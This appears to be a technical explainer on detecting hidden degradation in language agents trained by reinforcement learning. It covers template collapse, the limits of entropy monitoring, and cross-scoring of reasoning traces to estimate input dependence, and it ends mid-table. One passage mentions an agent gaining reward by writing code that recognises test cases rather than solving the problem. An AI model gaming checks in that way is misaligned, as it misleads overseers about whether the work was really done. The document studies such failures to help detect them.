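# Detecting hidden degradation in language agents trained by reinforcement learning: tests of input sensitivity and their limits

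## How multi-turn agents are trained, and what success rate leaves out

A language agent is a large language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a search, clicking a button or moving a piece on a grid, and reading the result of each before acting again. Developers often improve such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make the attempts that earned more reward more likely. They usually track the average reward and the success rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completes. Both can hold steady or even rise while the agent gets worse. Its written reasoning may turn into boilerplate, or its actions may stop depending on the task. This report calls any other quantity used to detect such degradation, during or after training, a *gauge*.

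### One step of training

In a shopping task, the *task description*, the part of the input that states what the user wants, might ask for a red shirt under $30. The model reads it along with general instructions, the current web page and a record of earlier pages and clicks. Everything the model sees before it responds is its *context*, which in some set-ups also includes its earlier reasoning. The model then writes a *reasoning trace*, the text that comes before its choice of action, and then the action, such as a click on a search result. The shop's software carries out the click and returns a new page, sometimes with a reward. "Multi-turn" means this cycle repeats until the model buys something or runs out of turns. One complete attempt is a *rollout*.

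A single rollout is weak evidence of how well the model did, because tasks vary in difficulty. Training therefore usually compares several attempts at the same task. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drew 8 tasks in each iteration and had the model attempt each one 16 times, with at most 5 turns and 10 actions per attempt. The 16 rollouts of one task form a *group*. The 128 rollouts were used to update the model a few times, and the updated model then produced a new set, for up to 200 iterations.

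The comparison yields a number for each rollout, the *advantage*:

advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of reward in the group

If 4 of 16 rollouts succeed with a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0, the mean is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure one of about −0.6. The update makes the text of the successes more probable and the text of the failures less probable. In this scheme, every token (word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, including the tokens of the reasoning. Reasoning that contributed nothing to a success therefore gets as much credit as reasoning that caused it.

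The other common way to get an advantage is a *critic*, a second model that learns to predict how much reward is still to come from a given point, so that the advantage can differ from token to token. Four pieces of machinery build on these comparisons:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) typically takes its advantages from a critic and clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, so that one update gains nothing by pushing the ratio beyond a set range.
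- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the critic, and uses the group's mean and standard deviation as above.
- The KL penalty subtracts an amount that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model.
- The entropy bonus adds an amount that grows with the randomness of the output, which keeps the model trying alternatives.

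*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to *RAGEN*, gives the full objective as the expected advantage, minus the weighted KL penalty, plus the weighted entropy bonus. Only the advantage depends on reward. The other two terms act on every trace in the same way, whether or not the trace is relevant to its task.

### The test environments

Most of the evidence on hidden degradation comes from small simulated worlds, where researchers can repeat a task exactly or change one part of it.

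| Environment | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked cells of a grid; the agent cannot pull a box back, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable |
| FrozenLake | Cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole, although some moves slip sideways |
| WebShop | Find and buy a product that matches a written request in a simulated online shop |
| ALFWorld | Do household chores described in text, such as putting an object into a safe |
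| ScienceWorld | Carry out simple science procedures in text, such as heating a substance or connecting a circuit |

FrozenLake success rates in *RAGEN* and *RAGEN-2* are not comparable because the papers use different versions of the game. A move goes where the agent intended only one time in three in *RAGEN*, but 98% of the time in *RAGEN-2*.

### Equal success, unequal agents

Suppose two agents are tested on ten small grids, each with a goal to the left or right of the start. In seven of the grids, the goal is on the right. The first agent always goes right, whatever the map shows, and scores 70%. The second reads the map and heads for the goal, but misreads three maps in ten, so it also scores 70%. If both are then tested on ten grids where only two have the goal on the right, the first agent's score drops to 20%. The second still scores about 70%, provided that its misreadings don't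 depend on which side the goal is on.

Neither success rate nor average reward distinguishes these agents on the original ten grids. Training may not correct the first agent either. If moves never slip, its rollouts of a given grid all end the same way, so each reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. GRPO then has no reward signal to train the agent to use the map.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a real counterpart, though in a neural network that plays video games from pixels rather than a language model. In the game CoinRun, a figure runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training with PPO, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the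 end of the level. It could still run and jump well, but it had learned to use that skill to go right rather than to get the coin.

A later replication shows how misleading the bare number can be. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random placement, which looks like a mediocre but genuine coin collector. A script that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The coin often happens to lie on the way. Without the script's score beside it, the agent's 59% is close to uninterpretable. (The indifference was perhaps not total: Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy for which the coin was invisible.)

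In this game, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level coped with coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the upper right corner, and it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. Varying the training tasks is therefore a sensible precaution, but it requires knowing which feature to vary and by how much, and the success rate on the original levels doesn't show either.

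Success rate also doesn't measure how the agent arrived at its actions. In *RAGEN*, the average length of the reasoning traces in Sokoban fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. Shorter traces are not necessarily a fault, since a practised agent may need fewer words. But a variant that skipped the reasoning altogether solved 20.7% of the puzzles, against 21.5% for the agent that reasoned, so the traces added little. Wang and colleagues also found stronger evidence of a problem, in rollouts that earned high rewards despite incoherent or invented reasoning. They suspect that a delayed reward based on the outcome often fails to separate coherent reasoning from lucky trial and error.

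Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, defines this situation generally: a measurement is blind to a failure if it returns the values of a healthy system while the system is failing, and no other measurement in use detects the failure. The blindness is "incidental" if an available measurement would have detected the failure but was not in use, and "structural" if no available measurement would have. The grid example is incidental, because testing on a second set of grids with the goals moved would reveal the failure. Bajaj is a single independent researcher and the paper's evidence is uneven, but it cites a relevant case from another study, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of the outputs fell 6.5-fold.

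### Four kinds of degradation

"Getting worse" covers several different things, and they need not occur together.

In *templated reasoning*, the traces stop reflecting the task. The agent writes much the same plan whether the goal is on the left or the right of the grid. *RAGEN-2* focuses on a form called template collapse, in which traces still vary between attempts and so appear healthy.

*Actions that ignore the task* are a fault in what the agent does, regardless of what it writes. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, give the example of a product page on which the recorded action selects the colour blue. If the request is changed to red but the page stays the same, an agent that still selects blue is continuing a familiar sequence of clicks. Most of their evidence comes from models that learned to imitate recorded demonstrations, and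 they used reinforcement learning on only one small model. The fault is therefore not limited to reinforcement learning, and how common it is there remains less certain.

*Narrowed behaviour* means the agent relies on a small set of action patterns that score dependably, explores less and corrects fewer of its own mistakes. It may still respond to the task. In their review of earlier work, Wang and colleagues distinguish this from templated reasoning, because the reasoning can go stale while the behaviour remains effective, and in some settings the reasoning goes stale first.

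An agent can also *earn reward without doing what the user wanted*, for instance by writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem.

A test that detects one of these failures may miss another. On the grids, an agent could write a different, accurate description of every map and then move to the right regardless. A test of whether its traces depend on the task would find no problem, but moving the goal and checking the next move would reveal the fault. An agent that recites a stock paragraph before each correct move would pass the test of its moves and fail the test of its traces. An agent that has settled on one route to each goal passes both tests, and its weakness appears only when something blocks the route. An agent that exploits a flaw in the scoring may also pass both, because it may attend closely to the map.

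### What a good gauge would do

Ideally, a metric would change before the success rate falls. The gradient norm, which measures the size of the model's updates, is an example of one that changes too late. In *RAGEN*, it spiked at about step 90 in the FrozenLake runs with PPO, when the average reward also collapsed, and Wang and colleagues judge recovery unlikely once such spikes begin. A developer who wants to stop a run or return to an earlier copy of the model needs notice well before that.

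A warning signal should also stay level in healthy runs, which trace length does not. *RAGEN* includes a simple game of choosing between two options with different payoffs. Traces in this game shrank from 66 tokens to 18 over 200 steps, yet the trained agent scored 100% on a pair of options with new names, so an alarm based on length would have gone off during a successful run. Output randomness has a similar defect, since it can fall simply because the agent has become good at the task.

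Whether developers use a measure during training depends on how much extra compute and staff time it needs. They can run it at every step if it uses only the rollouts that training has already produced. If it needs fresh episodes, or specially written tasks with checked answers, it takes hardware and staff time away from training, and in practice developers will run it only now and then.

Finally, a measure should mean the same thing across tasks, which raw reward statistics do not. FrozenLake gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation of reward within a large group cannot exceed about 0.5. Sokoban gives 10 for finishing the puzzle, with smaller rewards and penalties for boxes and steps, so a group split evenly between solved and unsolved puzzles has a standard deviation of 5 or more. A standard deviation of 0.5 therefore indicates the greatest possible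 variation in FrozenLake but near-uniform results in Sokoban. A single alarm threshold for both will cause false alarms in FrozenLake or miss real problems in Sokoban.

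## Variation within a task and variation between tasks

An agent that always moves to the right, whatever map it is given, can still write a different paragraph before every move. If the paragraphs differ only by chance, a reader could not tell from them which map the agent was given. Detecting this requires separating the variation among responses to the same input from the variation caused by changes in the input. In information theory, conditional entropy measures the first and mutual information measures the second, and they add up to the total entropy of the responses.

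### The entropy identity

Let X be the input and Z the reasoning trace. The *entropy* of the traces, H(Z), measures how unpredictable a trace is to someone who does not know the input:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of trace z averaged over all inputs, and the sum is over all possible traces. Base-2 logarithms give the entropy in bits. If N traces are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N, so four such traces have an entropy of 2 bits.

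The *conditional entropy*, H(Z|X), also called *within-task entropy*, measures how unpredictable the trace remains to someone who knows the input. It is the entropy of the traces for each input, averaged over the inputs.

*Mutual information*, I(X;Z), measures how much a trace reveals about the input that produced it, or its *input dependence*:

I(X;Z) = average of log₂ [p(z|x) / p(z)]

The fraction compares the probability of a trace under its own input with its probability across all inputs. If the input makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The logarithm also splits into log₂ p(z|x) minus log₂ p(z), whose averages are −H(Z|X) and −H(Z), so the definitions give

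H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

In *RAGEN-2*, X is the whole context before a turn, including earlier reasoning, and Z is the reasoning of that turn, without the action. The example below has one context per task, so "input" and "task" mean the same thing there.

### Four regimes

Suppose that an agent faces two equally likely tasks, one with the goal on the left and one with the goal on the right. Wang and colleagues distinguish four regimes, according to whether within-task entropy and input dependence are high or low. In the two-task case each regime has exact values, in bits:

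| Reasoning traces | Total entropy | Within-task entropy | Input dependence | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task has its own four equally likely traces | 3 | 2 | 1 | Diverse reasoning |
| Both tasks share the same four equally likely traces | 2 | 2 | 0 | Template collapse |
| Each task has one trace of its own | 1 | 0 | 1 | Compressed reasoning |
| Both tasks share a single trace | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low-entropy collapse |

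With diverse reasoning, there are eight equally likely traces, so the total entropy is 3 bits. Each task has four possible traces, so 2 bits remain once the task is known. The other bit is the information the trace gives about the task, which is the maximum for two equally likely tasks.

*Template collapse* has the same within-task entropy of 2 bits. The agent still has four phrasings, but it uses the same four whichever side the goal is on. Compressed reasoning looks worse than template collapse when judged only by the variety of the text, but it may be harmless, because one correct plan per map can be enough on a small grid.

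An agent can also drift gradually from the first regime to the second. Suppose that half of its traces come from the task's own four and the other half from four new ones shared by all tasks. Each task now has eight equally likely traces, so within-task entropy has risen from 2 bits to 3, while input dependence has halved to 0.5 bits. Once every trace comes from the shared stock, within-task entropy is back at 2 bits and input dependence is 0. Anyone who recorded only within-task entropy would see no difference between the start and the end of the drift. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if a fraction α of the traces comes from a stock that is the same for every input, input dependence is at most (1 − α) times what it was without that stock.

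Their training runs include partial cases. In one Sokoban comparison, the runs differed in which groups of rollouts they learned from. In one run, with an estimated entropy of 5.31, only 47% of traces fit their own input better than any other input in the batch. In another, with an entropy of 1.47, 89% did. Neither run had collapsed completely, but the traces in the higher-entropy run were more varied and less specific to the puzzle.

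### What an entropy monitor computes

Training software usually computes entropy token by token rather than over whole traces. At each position in a response, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software takes the entropy of that distribution. It then averages over positions and responses. *No Free Lunch* (2025) and *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) both give such formulas for reasoning models (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer). In both formulas, every next-token probability is conditional on the prompt and the text so far.

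The number therefore reflects H(Z|X). The calculation never compares a trace written for one task with another task, so it cannot estimate p(z), the probability of the trace across tasks, which both H(Z) and I(X;Z) require. Averaging over more tasks does not help, because it only averages more conditional values. Scoring traces against other tasks in the batch provides the comparison needed to estimate input dependence.

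The logged number measures even within-task entropy only indirectly. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) points out that it is an average per token, whereas the entropy of a complete response is the expected sum over its tokens. If traces of 100 tokens average 0.5 bits per token, a whole trace has an entropy of 50 bits. If they later shrink to 40 tokens at 1 bit each, the logged number doubles, but the entropy of a whole trace falls to 40 bits. The average also mixes reasoning with formatting, and successful attempts with failed ones.

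### The case for watching entropy

Developers monitor entropy because reinforcement learning tends to reduce it. Each update favours what worked, which concentrates the distribution and leaves fewer alternatives to sample in the next round, until the rollouts are too similar for the model to learn much from comparing them. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical result that low entropy limits the size of the model's updates.

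The standard reference is the work of Ganqu Cui and colleagues on reasoning models. Their summary in verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the training library verl, relates performance R to entropy H by

R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Performance rises as entropy falls, but with diminishing returns. Going from an entropy of 1 to 0.5 gains about 1.07a, going from 0.5 to 0 gains only 0.65a, and at zero entropy performance reaches its ceiling of b − a. Cui and colleagues trace the decline to updates that make already probable tokens more probable. Rewarding a rare token has the opposite effect, but in their runs the narrowing effect dominated throughout.

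They also tested a remedy that limits the updates most responsible for the decline in entropy. When the baseline's entropy levelled off, entropy with the remedy was still more than ten times as high. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 45.8 to 52.2 for one with 32 billion. These gains are compatible with the formula, which describes ordinary training, where performance rises as entropy falls. The remedy changes the course of training. Neither result identifies a value of entropy that is healthy in itself.

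In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a GRPO run had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, and its test score levelled off at around the same step. The score of a run with a conventional entropy bonus levelled off there too, while its entropy began to swing sharply. With the paper's own method, entropy stayed steady and the score kept rising. Too much randomness can also harm training. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an "entropy explosion", in which noise drowns out the learning signal, and argues for keeping entropy within a range.

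Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *EPO* that the main problem for agents acting over many turns is oscillating entropy rather than entropy collapse. Their tasks can run to more than 30 turns, with a reward only at the end. The same parameters produce every turn, so making early turns more exploratory also affects later ones. With ordinary PPO, entropy fluctuated severely while reward stagnated. EPO adds an entropy bonus and a penalty on tokens whose entropy leaves a band around the average of all earlier training steps. On ScienceWorld, adding EPO to PPO raised average success after convergence from 38.4% to 96.8% on the kinds of task seen in training. GRPO, already at 81.6%, gained only about two points, so the benefit is large mainly where the baseline is unstable.

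These results justify logging entropy, which adds negligible overhead. But they concern whether a model keeps learning, and none of them tests whether its reasoning depends on the task.

### Specialisation or loss of exploration

In the stable run that Xu and colleagues plot, entropy fell 75%, from 1.2 to 0.3, while reward improved consistently. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a search agent whose entropy fell 63%, from 0.188 to 0.070, over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. The tasks and models differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the successful run had the larger relative fall, so a developer could not have identified the failing run by the size of the drop.

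Different changes can lower entropy by the same amount. Suppose a model has eight equally likely responses to a problem, four correct and four wrong, for an entropy of 3 bits. If training removes the four wrong ones, entropy falls to 2 bits and success rises from 50% to 100%. If training instead removes two correct and two wrong ones, entropy also falls to 2 bits, but success stays at 50%. The model has specialised in the first case, but in the second it has lost half of its correct responses without becoming more accurate.

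Yu and colleagues make this exact by splitting the entropy of a response to a given problem according to whether it succeeds:

total = uncertainty about success + p₊ × (entropy among successes) + p₋ × (entropy among failures)

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of success and failure. In the example, the starting value is 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 bits. The specialised model has 0 + 1 × 2 + 0 = 2, and the narrowed one 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Among the successes they separate further between different solution strategies and different wordings of one strategy, since losing spare wordings need not matter.

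They then trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 mathematics problems with six algorithms. Entropy did not predict which models performed best. One algorithm drove entropy close to zero a quarter of the way through training, at least for the smaller model, yet its final models solved 61% and 71% of a standard set of problems. For all twelve trained models, failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones, and on questions with enough of both kinds the difference was statistically clear for ten. Entropy therefore falls partly because models fail less often. But every trained model that they could assess also used a smaller variety of correct strategies than before, so specialisation and narrowing can happen together. The experiment used one random seed and single-turn mathematics, which limits what it can show about agents.

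Other work on reasoning models is similarly divided. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers trained models to reduce entropy and saw performance improve, and it questions whether the two are causally linked. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the correlation between them depends heavily on the task, but that a collapse in entropy is associated with miscalibration, meaning that the model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right.

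### Can an entropy bonus lower input dependence?

When entropy falls, the natural response is to strengthen the entropy bonus. Wang and colleagues argue that this can make reasoning less dependent on the input. The argument starts from the identity. Writing it once for the model before a change and once for the model after, and subtracting, gives

change in I(X;Z) = change in H(Z) − change in H(Z|X)

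If the bonus raises within-task entropy more than it raises total entropy, input dependence falls by the difference. This step is proved and holds for any change to a model.

The other step is the claim that an entropy bonus raises within-task entropy more than it raises variation between tasks. Wang and colleagues call this only "plausible". They reason that the bonus rewards varied outputs for each input but does nothing to make the outputs for different inputs differ from each other.

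The two-task example shows why the step can fail. The agent starts with one trace per task, "the goal is on the left" and "the goal is on the right", so within-task entropy is 0 and input dependence is 1 bit. A bonus then pushes the agent to use four traces for each task. If it finds four wordings of each statement, within-task entropy and total entropy both rise by 2 bits, and input dependence stays at 1 bit. But it might instead replace both statements with the same four general remarks about planning carefully. Within-task entropy then rises by 2 bits but total entropy by only 1, so input dependence falls to 0. The bonus is the same size in both cases. Which one occurs depends on the reward and on what the model can easily write.

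The experiments in *RAGEN-2* do not confirm the argument. In one comparison, estimated input dependence fell sharply in the baseline run but stayed steady in a run with entropy regularisation, the opposite of what the argument would suggest. When Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the bonus, within-task entropy changed more than input dependence did, and pushing entropy too high made training unstable. So a bonus can dilute reasoning with generic text, but there is no good evidence that it usually does. A recovery in entropy after a developer raises the bonus is also poor evidence that the reasoning has recovered.

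Wang and colleagues prove that if a model's output stays close to the reference model's for every input, as the KL penalty encourages, its input dependence also stays close to the reference model's. They treat this guarantee as qualitative because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of possible traces, and that number is enormous for text. The theorem is in tension with their account of template collapse, in which the KL penalty is one of the factors that reduce differences between the model's responses to different inputs. If the reference model's reasoning depends on the task, keeping the trained model close to it should help to preserve that dependence.

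### Surface measures

Some simpler measures need only the text of the responses. Lexical measures count shared word sequences; self-BLEU, for example, scores each text by how much of its phrasing recurs in the others. Embedding measures turn each text into a vector and compute how far apart the vectors lie. Both measure variation within a task, as entropy does, when they are applied to the traces of that task alone. If the traces of all tasks are pooled, they give a single total that mixes variation within tasks with variation between them. Wang, Gui and colleagues therefore warn in *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of *RAGEN-2*, that surface diversity can miss template collapse just as entropy does. Comparing overlap within tasks with overlap between tasks would come closer to detecting template collapse. Even then, a trace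 that began by copying out the map would look specific to its task even if the plan that followed were the same for every task.

Response length is the easiest measure to log. *RAGEN-2* reports that reasoning shortened steadily in eight environments, including robot manipulation, navigation and spatial puzzles, and Wang and colleagues interpret this as a behavioural sign of template collapse. However, two of the eight plots show Sokoban, one with ordinary training and one with their filter for preventing collapse, and length fell in both. If the filter preserves input dependence, as they report, then reasoning also shortens when it still depends on the input.

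Reasoning can become shorter without collapsing. If an agent writes "go left" in one task and "go right" in another, those two words are enough to tell the tasks apart, whereas a 300-token preamble on the importance of planning that appears in both is no help. In the two-option game from *RAGEN*, traces shortened during a successful run. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* found that its entropy regularisation made responses somewhat longer, possibly because a less certain model tends to keep writing. Responses can also lengthen when training fails. When one of the 7-billion-parameter models trained by Yu and colleagues broke down, its responses grew until they hit the token limit. A sudden change in length is therefore a reason to read some traces, but its direction does not identify the fault.

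Format validity, the share of responses with the required structure, detects that kind of breakdown. Over 400 steps, the share of the failing model's responses with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%, and its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. The drop in accuracy already made the failure obvious, so the format check mainly helped to explain it.

Template collapse leaves the format intact. In *RAGEN-2*, some runs kept near-perfect format validity while their estimated input dependence was low. This is unsurprising, because training deducts 0.1 from the agent's reward for a malformed response, and a stock paragraph in the right place passes the format check just as a plan for the actual map does.

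## Scoring reasoning against other tasks in the batch

A stock paragraph of reasoning can look normal beside its own task, so to detect it a developer has to check whether it would fit other tasks just as well. *RAGEN-2*, by Wang and colleagues, introduces *cross-scoring*, which automates this check by computing how probable each reasoning trace is given each input in the batch.

### The score matrix

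The procedure uses traces that training has already produced:

1. Take P inputs, each with the G traces that the model wrote for it. In the main experiments of *RAGEN-2*, P is 8 and G is 16, which gives 128 traces.
2. Place a trace after one of the inputs, whether or not it belongs there, and run the model over the text. The model writes nothing new. At each position it assigns a probability to the token that the trace actually contains, given that input and the earlier tokens.
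3. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities. The sum is L[i,k,j], the log-likelihood of trace k of input i under input j.
4. Repeat this for every trace and every input. The result is a matrix with 128 rows and 8 columns. In each row, one column belongs to the input that really produced the trace.

Only the reasoning tokens count toward the score, so a correct move does not raise the score of generic reasoning that precedes it. The scores use natural logarithms, so they are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

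Two numbers then summarise each row, both divided by the length of the trace in tokens:

matched = L[i,k,i] / length

marginal = log [ (1/P) Σⱼ exp L[i,k,j] ] / length

The matched score is the average log-probability per token under the trace's own input. The marginal score uses the trace's average probability across all P inputs, and so approximates log p(z), the quantity that an ordinary entropy monitor never computes. (Long traces have log-likelihoods in the hundreds below zero, and their exponentials can round to zero in a computer. The code has to subtract the largest score in the row first and add it back afterwards.)

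### Retrieval accuracy and the estimated information

*Retrieval accuracy* is the share of traces that score highest under their own input. In *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues describe each trace as a query that should retrieve its own input from the batch. If the model writes the same text for every task, every trace retrieves the same input, and accuracy is 1/P for a batch of P inputs.

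That floor is 12.5% with 8 inputs and 1.56% with 64. *RAGEN-2* gives the 64-input figure as its example, although its main training batches contain 8 tasks. A reported accuracy is hard to interpret without P, because 15% would indicate near-total collapse in a batch of 8 but is almost ten times chance in a batch of 64.

Retrieval accuracy ignores the margin by which an input wins. The *per-sequence estimate* of input dependence measures that margin. It is the average, over all traces, of

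L[i,k,i] − log [ (1/P) Σⱼ exp L[i,k,j] ]

The *per-token estimate* divides each difference by the length of the trace, which makes it the average of matched minus marginal.

A batch of three tasks with one trace each shows how far the two kinds of score can diverge:

| Trace | Score under task A | Score under task B | Score under task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for A | −40.0 | −40.1 | −40.2 |
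| Written for B | −40.3 | −40.1 | −40.2 |
| Written for C | −40.2 | −40.1 | −40.0 |

Every trace scores highest under its own task, so retrieval accuracy is 100%. For the trace written for A, the average probability over the three tasks corresponds to a log-likelihood of about −40.10, which is only 0.10 below the trace's score of −40.0 under A. The other two rows give the same gap, so the estimate is about 0.10 nats. The maximum for three tasks is log 3, or 1.10 nats.

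Someone who considered the three tasks equally likely and then read one of these traces would give its true source a probability of 37%, up from 33%. If those probabilities are right, and each trace comes from a task picked at random, three correct retrievals out of three would happen only about 5% of the time. Luck could explain that result for three traces, but not for 128. If a large batch keeps showing near-perfect retrieval with a tiny estimate, the model's scores probably don't describe how it chose its words.

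### The ceiling on the estimate

The limit of log 3 is a case of a general rule. The average inside the logarithm includes the trace's own input, so it can never be smaller than that input's share:

(1/P) Σⱼ exp L[i,k,j] ≥ (1/P) exp L[i,k,i]

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L[i,k,i] − log [ (1/P) Σⱼ exp L[i,k,j] ] ≤ log P

The per-sequence estimate therefore cannot exceed log P, which is 2.08 nats with 8 inputs and 4.16 with 64. The estimate approaches this limit when the trace is practically impossible under every input but its own.

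A trace needs very little task-specific content to score near the maximum. Suppose eight maps have their goals on different squares, and the agent writes the same paragraph for each map except for one word that names the goal square. If that word has a probability of 99% under its own map and 1% under each of the others, the estimate is 2.01 out of a possible 2.08. A trace that analyses the whole map in detail could score only 0.07 higher, so scores near the maximum cannot be used to distinguish a thorough plan from a template with one word changed.

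The difference has a ceiling but no floor. Suppose seven of eight traces are at the ceiling and the eighth is 20 nats more likely under another input than under its own. The eighth trace's difference is about −18, which brings the average down to −0.42 even though retrieval accuracy is 87.5%. A model that scores its own traces will almost never produce such a case, because the chance that it writes something e²⁰ times likelier under another given input is at most e⁻²⁰. A clearly negative average is therefore a reason to look for a bug, such as traces paired with the wrong inputs.

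The per-token estimate cannot exceed log P divided by the trace length. With 8 inputs, that limit is 0.010 nats for a 200-token trace and 0.021 for a 100-token trace. Shortening the traces can therefore raise the score without making them more specific. Suppose an agent's traces are 200 tokens long and carry 2.0 nats each, and after further training they are 100 tokens long and carry 1.2 nats each. The information per trace has fallen by 40%, but the per-token estimate has risen from 0.010 to 0.012.

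In *RAGEN*'s Sokoban runs, average trace length fell from 307 tokens to 90, which would have raised the ceiling on the per-token estimate for a trace of average length from 0.007 to 0.023. The per-token estimate also gives short traces more weight within a batch, since a 20-token trace can contribute ten times as much as a 200-token one. Dividing the per-sequence estimate by log P avoids both problems, because the result is at most 1 whatever the trace's length.

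### Variants of the score

*RAGEN-2* defines a family of six scores, all computed from the same matrix:

| Score | Computation | Value under complete collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy | Share of traces that score highest under their own input | 1/P |
| Recall@k | Share of traces whose own input is among the k highest, for k of 2, 4 or 8 | k/P |
| Per-sequence estimate | Average difference, not divided by length | 0 |
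| Per-token estimate | Average of matched minus marginal | 0 |
| Z-score | Per-token estimate divided by the standard deviation of the marginal scores in the batch | 0 |
| Z-score with moving average | The same, with the standard deviation smoothed over training steps | 0 |

Recall@k counts a trace as correct if its true input is among the k highest-scoring inputs, even if it isn't first. With 8 inputs, recall@8 is therefore 100% whatever the traces contain. Wang and colleagues plot recall@8 among the measures that fall sharply in an unfiltered run, so that plot must come from a larger batch than their standard one.

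The z-score is meant to make the readings steadier, but its denominator, the standard deviation of the marginal scores, reflects how much the traces in a batch differ in predictability, which is unrelated to input dependence. Suppose matched minus marginal stays at 0.008 while the standard deviation falls from 0.05 to 0.02. The z-score then rises from 0.16 to 0.38 (the formula adds 0.001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). Traces that converge on stock phrasing could plausibly cause this fall, since they would become similar in predictability.

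With the moving average, the denominator is 90% of its previous value plus 10% of the current standard deviation. In the same example, it would drop only to 0.047 after one step and about 0.03 after ten, so the spurious rise would be gradual. The average smooths only the denominator, and the difference in the numerator still varies from batch to batch. Anyone who logs a z-score should also log the raw difference.

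The choice of score also affects how to read the published numbers. *RAGEN-2* uses "MI proxy" (MI stands for mutual information) to mean retrieval accuracy in one set of experiments. In a comparison of two ways to filter rollouts, it reports an MI proxy of 1.80, which is too high for an accuracy or for a per-token estimate with 8 inputs and traces of ordinary length. The value could be a per-sequence estimate or a z-score, which have different scales.

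The scores also come in two versions that cover different turns. The first-turn version uses only the reasoning before the agent's first action. The trajectory version samples reasoning from all turns of the rollout, which changes what the score measures, as one of the hard cases below shows.

### What a small batch can measure

Researchers who train models to represent images and sound have long used almost the same formula. InfoNCE, a standard bound for estimating mutual information, scores a true pair against mismatched ones. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) credits it to Oord and colleagues in 2018 and derives it in two steps. It first shows that replacing the conditional probability p(y|x) in the definition of mutual information with any other distribution can only lower the result. It then chooses a replacement that weights K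 candidates by a scoring function. The resulting lower bound on mutual information cannot exceed log K.

*Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025), citing Poole and colleagues (2019), describes the lower bound on mutual information as a joint term minus a marginal term, which is also the form of matched minus marginal. *Clustering by Maximizing Mutual Information Across Views* (2021) writes the bound with one y scored against several x, just as cross-scoring scores one trace against several inputs, and shows that log p(y|x) is an ideal scoring function. A language model scoring its own traces computes this function directly, whereas other applications have to train a network to approximate it.

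The bound holds for any scoring function, however poor. If the inputs are drawn independently from the pool of tasks, the per-sequence estimate averaged over many batches is therefore no higher than the true input dependence. A high score, averaged over enough batches, is good evidence that the traces depend on the input. Detecting collapse relies on low scores, but a low score may mean that the traces don't depend on the input, that the batch is small, or that the scoring function is unsuitable.

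A better formula would not remove the ceiling either. McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee with high confidence a lower bound greater than roughly the logarithm of the number of samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information. Certifying 9.2 nats takes about 10,000 samples. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) predicts that when the true value is above the ceiling, an estimate with a powerful enough scoring function will be close to log K.

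For an agent, the consequence is that a great deal of input dependence can disappear before the score moves. Suppose the pool of tasks is very large and consists of N equally common kinds, and that each trace reveals the kind of task but nothing else about it. The true input dependence is then log N, and the expected readings are as follows:

| Kinds of task the traces distinguish | True value (nats) | Estimate, P = 8 | Accuracy, P = 8 | Estimate, P = 64 | Accuracy, P = 64 |
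|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 2.08 | 100% | 4.15 | 100% |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.03 | 97% | 3.77 | 74% |
| 8 | 2.08 | 1.56 | 66% | 2.02 | 12.5% |
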